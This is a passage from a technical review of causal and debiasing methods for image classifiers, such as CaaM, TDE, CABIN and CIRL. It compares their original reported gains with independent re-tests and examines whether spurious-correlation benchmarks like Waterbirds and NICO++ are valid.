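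An object mask identifies the background, which is why background swapping could correct Waterbirds classifiers even when the training data had no exceptions to the correlation. A mask can't show whether the label depends on shape or color, because both belong to the object, but a written description can specify, for instance, that the label refers to the digit and not the color of its ink. However, models that link text to images learn from photographs with correlations of their own, as CLIP's poor results on Waterbirds showed.

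An architecture can also encode a guess about what is spurious. ReBias, for example, discourages reliance on small-patch features. This helps if the misleading cue is a local texture but could hurt if the texture helps identify the object, as an animal's fur does.

Perhaps the most common assumption is that a network learns shortcuts first. On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues found that reference networks worked better before they had finished training, and suspect that ERM learns easy features such as background color first. More recent methods by Fazla and Hashemi (2026) and by Kappiyath and colleagues (2025) also treat what a network learns early or easily as the likely shortcut. Their strong results on several benchmarks show that this is often a good guess for images with artificial biases, but it is still a guess, because in World B the easy feature could be the right one.

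CaaM makes much the same assumption. Its mirror-image attention maps don't by themselves determine which one covers the object and which covers the context. That depends on the first splits, which Wang and colleagues build, much as in EIIL, from an ordinary network that they expect to rely on context. Each later round builds on these splits and could reinforce an early mistake.

Wang and colleagues' convergence proof doesn't rule this out. Even if causal features did predict the label equally well in every split, as the proof assumes, the proof would show only that training doesn't push CaaM away from the ideal splits once it has them, not that training reaches them from an arbitrary starting point.

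The NICO experiment suited CaaM's assumption. For each animal, Wang and colleagues made the most common context as distinctive as possible, such as grass for dogs, snow for cats and forest for bears. These contexts helped predict the animal, so an ordinary network was likely to learn them, which left a real shortcut for CaaM to remove.

Under this assumption, CaaM would mistake the wrong feature for the confounder if the strongest cue were an imperfect feature of the object itself. Suppose a lesion's color predicts whether it is malignant 90% of the time, and the presence of a ruler in the photograph does so 80% of the time. An ordinary network would rely mainly on color. CaaM's first splits would then separate lesions with typical colors from those with misleading ones, and training would push the causal attention away from color and toward the ruler. The new network could be less reliable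 than the ordinary one. A small test set labeled for whether a ruler is present could reveal the mistake, because the new network would do worst on photographs where the ruler suggests the wrong diagnosis.

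## Whether the gains last on new data and newer models

Wang and colleagues built the NICO training set for CaaM, and its contexts suited the method's assumptions. Tests by other researchers are more informative because the inventors did not choose the data, the network or the baselines. Such tests are scarce, and most appear in papers that propose a rival method. Researchers have a reason to tune their own method more carefully than the older one, so a high score for the older method in such a paper is fairly good evidence for it, but a low score is weak evidence against it.

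### CaaM on a larger set of photographs

The clearest re-test of CaaM comes from a separate group, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Causal Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They kept the ResNet18 backbone but replaced NICO with its larger successor, NICO++, from which they used three data sets:

- The subset has 10 classes and only 2,870 training images. Four contexts appear in training, and two more appear only at test time.
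- Track 1 of the NICO Challenge, a public competition, has 88,866 training images, and all its contexts occur in every class.
- Track 2 has 57,425 training images, and each class also has some contexts of its own, which violates positivity.

The table gives accuracy in percent. For the two tracks, it refers to the competition's public test images.

| Method | Track 1 | Track 2 | Subset, validation | Subset, test |
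|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 58.07 | 47.11 | 44.73 | 45.93 |
| Mixup | 66.47 | 56.25 | 49.00 | 49.06 |
| Ordinary attention (CBAM) | 65.35 | 58.71 | 44.27 | 45.47 |
| CaaM | 72.93 | 66.44 | 43.93 | 46.44 |
| The testers' own method (BMCL) | 84.66 | 78.81 | 51.45 | 52.02 |

On the subset, CaaM had no clear advantage over ordinary attention, and Mixup did better than both. CaaM was 0.3 points worse than ordinary attention on the validation images and 1.0 point better on the test images, or about 17 of 1,755 photographs.

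On the larger tracks, CaaM beat ordinary attention by 7.6 and 7.7 points, compared with 4.2 in the original NICO experiment. It also beat Mixup by 6.5 and 10.2 points. This is the best independent result for any causal attention module, and it came from researchers who wanted to show that their own method was better.

They attribute the weak result on the subset to CaaM's use of a separate classifier for each split, since some of these classifiers see very few examples when the collection is small. That is plausible. On the tracks, however, ordinary attention alone raised accuracy by 7.3 and 11.6 points over the plain network, although it had made almost no difference on NICO or on the subset. Such a small module seems unlikely to have so large an effect, so the plain network may also have been trained less favorably. The paper reports no repeated runs.

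BMCL extends CaaM, so its developers had some interest in CaaM scoring well too. BMCL balances the splits and replaces the separate classifiers with one that learns to adapt quickly to each split, much as MAML does. On the subset, balancing alone raised CaaM's test accuracy from 46.44% to 47.46%, the new classifier alone raised it to 49.52%, and both together raised it to 52.02%. But the part of BMCL that contains the new classifier also trains on images blended with Mixup. Mixup alone had improved the plain network by 3.1 points, the same amount that the new classifier added to CaaM, so blending may account for much of that gain.

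The paper also shows where the networks attended in a few photographs. CaaM did better than the plain network and ordinary attention, but it still attended to the cyclist in a picture of a bicycle and the bench in a picture of a cat. Evidently, a method can do well on unfamiliar contexts and still rely on co-occurring objects in some images.

### Older causal methods in vision transformers

Several of the same researchers, at Shandong University, later tested whether older causal methods also help vision transformers. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Vision Transformers with Multi-Scale Causal Intervention for Long-Tailed Image Classification*, studied data sets in which a few common classes have most of the images. They compared three older methods:

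- TDE is the method of Tang, Huang and Zhang, which subtracts a pull toward common classes from the scores.
- xERM trains a network to do well under both unbalanced and balanced class proportions.
- CCIM is the confounder dictionary that Yang, Chen and colleagues designed for recognizing emotions.

The table shows overall accuracy in percent. CIFAR-100 contains small images in 100 classes. The ratios compare the number of training images in the most common class and the rarest class. TSCNet is Yan and colleagues' own method.

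| Network and method | CIFAR-100, 100:1 | CIFAR-100, 50:1 | CIFAR-100, 10:1 | VireoFood-172, 50:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 45.4 | 55.7 | 74.8 |
| ResNet-50 with TDE | 45.0 | 49.0 | 56.1 | 75.1 |
| ResNet-50 with xERM | 45.5 | 49.2 | 57.5 | 77.0 |
| ResNet-50 with TSCNet | 47.2 | 51.0 | 59.0 | 79.0 |
| Vision transformer | 79.5 | 81.7 | 88.5 | 81.1 |
| Transformer with TDE | 80.3 | 83.6 | 88.7 | 81.0 |
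| Transformer with xERM | 79.9 | 83.4 | 88.8 | 81.3 |
| Transformer with CCIM | 77.9 | 82.9 | 88.8 | 82.6 |
| Transformer with TSCNet | 86.0 | 87.7 | 90.5 | 84.7 |

On the most unbalanced data, TDE raised the convolutional network's accuracy by 4.6 points but the transformer's by only 0.8. On the rarest classes, the gains were 7.4 points for the convolutional network and 1.1 for the transformer. CCIM lowered the transformer's overall accuracy on the same data by 1.6 points, and its accuracy on rare classes from 61.3% to 56.7%.

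Yan and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to a transformer's features, which combine information from the whole image. They argue that this makes it harder for TDE and xERM, which correct the final scores for a bias toward common classes, to connect fine details with particular classes. Most of the remaining errors are between similar classes, such as "woman" and "girl", which a general correction for class frequency can't separate.

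However, the transformer also had fewer errors to remove, and the difference is less consistent when measured as a share of errors. At 100:1, TDE removed 7.7% of ResNet-50's errors and 3.9% of the transformer's, which fits the explanation. At 50:1, it removed a larger share of the transformer's errors (10.4%) than of ResNet-50's (6.6%). By this measure, xERM was less effective on the transformer in three of the four settings.

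The two networks probably differ in pretraining as well as architecture. A transformer that scores 79.5% on such an unbalanced dataset almost certainly benefited from pretraining on other images, while a ResNet-50 at 40.4% probably did not. The smaller gains could therefore come mostly from pretraining rather than the architecture. Testing both networks with the same pretraining would help separate the two effects.

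TSCNet gained about as many points on the transformer as on ResNet-50. Its first stage covers the main object in each training photograph and keeps the rest as a background. It then adds patches from randomly chosen backgrounds to the tokens of other images. Unlike attention weights, these random draws do not depend on the image, so this step is closer to the back-door formula than most dictionary methods. But each photograph keeps its own background, so a cow on grass becomes a cow on grass with some patches of sand. The first stage ends with a feature dictionary that uses attention weights.

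The second stage mixes the frequencies of different images to make altered copies that balance the classes. Of the 6.0 points that TSCNet gained over the transformer at 50:1, the first stage added 2.8 and the second 3.2. For rare classes, the second stage added 7.1 of the 10.7 points, so most of their gain came from balancing the data. The dictionary's contents made only a small difference. Used alone, the dictionary raised accuracy from 81.7% to 82.8%, while random vectors in its place raised it to 82.1%.

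With learned prompts added to the transformer, TSCNet beat LPT, a prompt method that makes no causal claims, by 0.7 to 4.5 points. These are real gains on a newer architecture, but the method's inventors reported them. The training and test data also differ mainly in class proportions, so the results provide little evidence about reliance on backgrounds.

### Back-door adjustment in CLIP

Large models trained on images and captions are rarely retrained for each task, so *CABIN* (Pang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applies back-door adjustment to a CLIP model that has already been trained. The method treats gender, race and age as confounders that affect both a photograph and CLIP's prediction, for example when CLIP classifies the person in a picture as a doctor or a nurse.

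CLIP represents images and texts as vectors in a shared space. CABIN trains a small network on 10 million captioned images to turn a text vector into the matching image vector. It feeds this network pairs of phrases such as "a photo of male nurse" and "a photo of female nurse", and takes the difference between the results as the direction of gender. It then removes that direction from the vector of every image. The last step is the adjustment, where φ̃(X) is the cleaned vector and a is a group:

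$$P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_a P\bigl(Y\mid\tilde\phi(X),a\bigr)\,P(a)$$

But CABIN computes the first factor from the cleaned vector and the text prompts alone, so it is the same for every a. It can then move outside the sum, and the frequencies P(a) add up to one:

$$\sum_a P\bigl(Y\mid\tilde\phi(X)\bigr)\,P(a)=P\bigl(Y\mid\tilde\phi(X)\bigr)$$

As written, the adjustment adds nothing to the prediction. The whole effect comes from removing the directions.

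To justify the last step, Pang and colleagues state that the formula requires the image and the attribute to be independent, and that removing the directions makes them approximately so. But if the two are independent, adjusting for the attribute changes nothing, so their argument also supports this result.

Removing the directions seems to work. The next table shows results for the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP on FACET, a collection of photographs for measuring fairness. Skew compares, on a logarithmic scale, a group's share of the confident predictions with its share of the images. The table gives the skew for the most favored group. DeAR and SFID are earlier methods for reducing bias.

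| Method | Gender skew | Race skew | Age skew | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 52.19 ± 0.57 |
| DeAR | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 51.41 ± 0.67 |
| SFID | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 51.55 ± 0.53 |
| CABIN | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 51.80 ± 0.48 |

CABIN reduced all three kinds of skew by more than half and lowered accuracy by about 0.4 points, which is within the variation between runs. On FairFace, a collection of portraits, DeAR had a lower gender skew than CABIN (0.22 compared with 0.25). The results support removing known directions from a pretrained model, provided that someone can name the attribute in words. The experiments do not test whether CLIP becomes more robust to distribution shift. They also do not include a version of CABIN without the final sum, so they provide no evidence for back-door adjustment.

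### Copied baselines

A causal method can appear in many later papers without anyone testing it again. One example is CIRL, introduced in *Causality Inspired Representation Learning for Domain Generalization* (Lv, Liang and colleagues, 2022). It randomly alters the frequencies of each image and trains features that stay the same despite those changes and are independent of each other. On PACS, CIRL reached an average accuracy of 86.32% with ResNet-18 and 90.12% with ResNet-50, beating MatchDG, another causally motivated method, by 1.76 and 4.01 points respectively. On Office-Home, it reached 67.12%.

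*Humanoid-inspired Causal Representation Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) uses CIRL as a baseline and lists the same three averages as the original CIRL paper. Eleven of the twelve scores for individual domains also match to the hundredth of a point, and the other differs by 0.01. Training involves random choices, so a new run would almost never reproduce a whole table this closely. The numbers must have come from the original paper, so they don't count as a second test.

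Copying scores from earlier papers is common and saves a lot of computation, but the old and new methods may have had different augmentation, tuning and rules for choosing the final network. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to such inconsistencies. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports 79.8% accuracy for ERM on PACS with ResNet-18 under DomainBed's rules. CIRL's published score is 6.5 points higher, but it isn't possible to tell how much of that difference is due to CIRL.

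Like CIRL, CICF (the gradient-based version of front-door adjustment) seems to have no published re-run by other researchers. The best available check is still the indirect comparison with the ERM scores of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz.

### When training removes the advantage

Some papers test their own methods under less favorable conditions. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) compares a new method, SaCRL, with recent baselines using a frozen backbone, so that any difference would come from the training objective. SaCRL had the best average accuracy on all three data sets, leading by 2.1 points on PACS, 4.2 on VLCS and 3.1 on Office-Home.

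The paper then repeats one test with a fully fine-tuned ResNet18. With photographs as the held-out domain in PACS, SaCRL lost its advantage, scoring 95.0% against 95.1% for ERM and 95.2% for IRM. This was only one domain, and probably the easiest, because many pretrained networks have already learned from photographs. Still, most people who use a network this small would fine-tune it, so the comparison with frozen weights may overstate the practical benefit.

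Pretraining generally makes such results harder to interpret because, under the usual rules, a method can start from a network that has already learned from labeled pictures resembling the "unseen" domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) therefore recommends training from scratch or pretraining without labels, and testing on several domains at once.

More training data can also shrink an advantage. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) trained classifiers on digits with misleading colors and varied only the number of training images. The table shows accuracy under shift, with standard deviations over five runs. The network in the last row received the digits in gray, so it could not use color.

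| Training | 500 images (%) | 2,000 images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.0 ± 2.5 | 90.0 ± 1.2 |
| IRM | 72.0 ± 2.2 | 91.0 ± 0.9 |
| Adversarial training against color | 74.5 ± 1.8 | 91.5 ± 1.0 |
| Gray digits | 82.0 ± 1.2 | 93.0 ± 0.8 |

With more training data, IRM's lead over ERM on colored digits fell from 3.0 points to 1.0, which is about the size of the variation between runs. CaaM's lead on NICO++ was larger on the bigger data sets. These results are compatible because CaaM needs enough images to fill its splits, while training ERM on a few thousand simple colored digits leaves little room for improvement.

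### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

The results of even a careful re-test depend on the data set. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared the worst-group accuracies that *Change is Hard* published for 22 methods. The results on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. Scores varied by a similar amount on both data sets, so the disagreement did not arise from one test being too easy to separate the methods.

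Bell and colleagues work at Meta and did not have a new training method to promote in this paper. They propose three requirements for a valid test of spurious correlations:

- **ERM failure:** an ordinary network should do much worse on some groups than on others.
- **Discriminative power:** different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity:** the test should rank methods much as similar tests do, and disagree more with tests that are less similar.

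The third requirement needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues train one network with ERM and another that gives rare groups more weight. They then compare how probable each network considers the correct labels in the worst test group:

$$K=\log\frac{P(Y_{\mathrm{worst}}\mid X_{\mathrm{worst}},\,M_{\mathrm{reweighted}})}{P(Y_{\mathrm{worst}}\mid X_{\mathrm{worst}},\,M_{\mathrm{ERM}})}$$

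A high K means that making the network rely less on the spurious correlation helps the worst group a lot, so the correlation is the main reason that group is difficult. K rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the link between bird and background in Waterbirds, and fell when they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray.

The table shows their results for seven image data sets. The first two requirements are measured by standard deviations in percentage points, and the third by the rate at which disagreement with other tests grows as K becomes less similar. Higher values are better for all three.

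| Data set | K | Spread between groups with ERM | Spread between methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet-9 backgrounds | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

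ImageNet-9 failed all three requirements. Animals vs. Plants, which Bell and colleagues built as a check, and MultiNLI, a text dataset, failed only the third. Bell and colleagues treat the others as valid, including Citybirds, a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds and the same K of 1.32. The boundary is partly a matter of judgment, since MetaShift passed although it separated the methods no better than Animals vs. Plants. Bell and colleagues also judged ImageNet-9 only as a test of worst-group accuracy, whereas Xiao and colleagues designed it to measure the gap in accuracy between images with matching and random backgrounds.

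NICO++ passed too, but its K was −0.47, which means that giving more weight to rare groups made the correct labels in the worst group less probable. Its difficulty apparently doesn't come from spurious correlation, so CaaM's large gains on it may reflect better features in general more than weaker reliance on context. But K depends on the network and on how researchers divide the images, and Bell and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and a different division from the NICO Challenge. Measuring K on the competition's tracks would be useful.

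One suggested way to choose a method is to compute K for the new data and use whatever works best on the benchmark with the closest K. On six of eight data sets, this beat the usual choice, which is the method with the best average over all benchmarks. Simple methods such as reweighting, resampling and Group DRO did well most consistently. The 22 methods tested did not include causal attention modules or confounder dictionaries.

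### Tests in which the shortcut still works

A more basic problem is that many tests of unfamiliar domains can favor a classifier that relies on a shortcut such as color. Suppose one classifier uses only shape and is right 80% of the time everywhere, while another uses only color and is right 90% of the time in training. If color still matches the label in 85% of the new images, the color classifier scores higher on the out-of-distribution test. The shape classifier scores higher only if color matches the label in fewer than 80% of the new images.

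Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks are on the wrong side of this threshold. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined show accuracy on the line, a pattern in which the networks that do best on familiar data also do best on unfamiliar data. If a benchmark penalized shortcuts, networks that gained accuracy by using them should lose accuracy under the shift, and the pattern should disappear.

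According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test is suitable only if the non-causal correlation reverses in the new data or becomes much weaker relative to the noise. A later version of the 2025 paper recommends looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations.

This offers another explanation for why ERM is so hard to beat on DomainBed. The causal methods may remove shortcuts successfully, but doing so lowers their accuracy if the shortcuts still work in the test data. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) makes a similar point about an earlier study in which models that used every feature beat models restricted to causal ones. Some features that don't cause the outcome are still stable, so a model that discards them loses useful information.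 The same paper notes that the link between some of the causal features and the outcome had changed, which violates the assumption behind using them.

This defense excuses a causal method for failing to beat ERM on these benchmarks, but it does not show that the method would beat ERM on a better benchmark.

Average accuracy can also hide a harmful shortcut. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 944 and 4,200 networks for each of several image data sets. They searched the unfamiliar test images for a subset on which networks with higher accuracy on familiar images did worse. To avoid finding such a subset by luck, they did the final check on networks they hadn't used in the search.

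Across networks, accuracy on familiar chest X-rays had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on X-rays from a new hospital system. But on a subset of 55,000 of the new X-rays, about three quarters of the total, the correlation was −0.60. Patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, were more common in that subset. On the wildlife photographs that Beery and colleagues collected, the correlation was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 images. That subset included partly hidden animals and infrared pictures, while the excluded photographs tended to resemble the training data, such as centered bobcats in daylight.

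The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was near zero for the images that networks misclassified most often, so the selected images are not simply the hardest ones. We would expect a negative correlation if better networks had learned to rely on cues that fail for these images, but the correlation doesn't prove that a spurious feature is responsible.

The largest such subset made up about 75% of the chest X-rays, 30% of VLCS and 25% of the wildlife photographs, but only 6% of PACS, where the networks had to recognize sketches. CICF, CIRL and several other causal methods reported their gains on PACS. A higher average on its sketches is probably better evidence that a method handles a new style than that it avoids harmful shortcuts.

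Newer models still need better tests of this kind. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected questions that large vision-language models get wrong because of spurious correlations, and the best model it tested answered only 37.9% of them correctly. The tested models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better, but scale had not eliminated the problem by then.

### Original and later gains

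The last table compares the original gains with those in later tests, in percentage points. CaaM's gains are relative to ordinary attention, and the others to the same kind of network without the method. DeVLBERT's results come from the re-test by Cornille and colleagues. The original and later tests often used different data, so a smaller later gain does not necessarily mean the first result was wrong.

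| Method | Backbone in later test | Kind of shift in later test | Original gain | Later gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaaM | ResNet18 | New contexts, few training images | +4.2 on NICO | +1.0 |
| CaaM | ResNet18 | NICO++ track 1, contexts shared by all classes | +4.2 on NICO | +7.6 |
| CaaM | ResNet18 | NICO++ track 2, some contexts unique to a class | +4.2 on NICO | +7.7 |
| TDE | ResNet-50 | Class proportions | +6.8 on ImageNet-LT | +0.3 to +4.6 |
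| TDE | Vision transformer | Class proportions | +6.8 on ImageNet-LT | −0.1 to +1.9 |
| CCIM | Vision transformer | Class proportions | +2.95 and +3.85 on emotions | −1.6 to +1.5 |
| DeVLBERT, image retrieval | Vision-language transformer | Web captions to human-written captions | +3.4 | −1.1 |
| DeVLBERT, zero-shot retrieval | Vision-language transformer | Web captions to human-written captions | +4.1 | +1.0 |
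| DeVLBERT, questions | Vision-language transformer | Web captions to questions about images | +0.6 | +0.6 |
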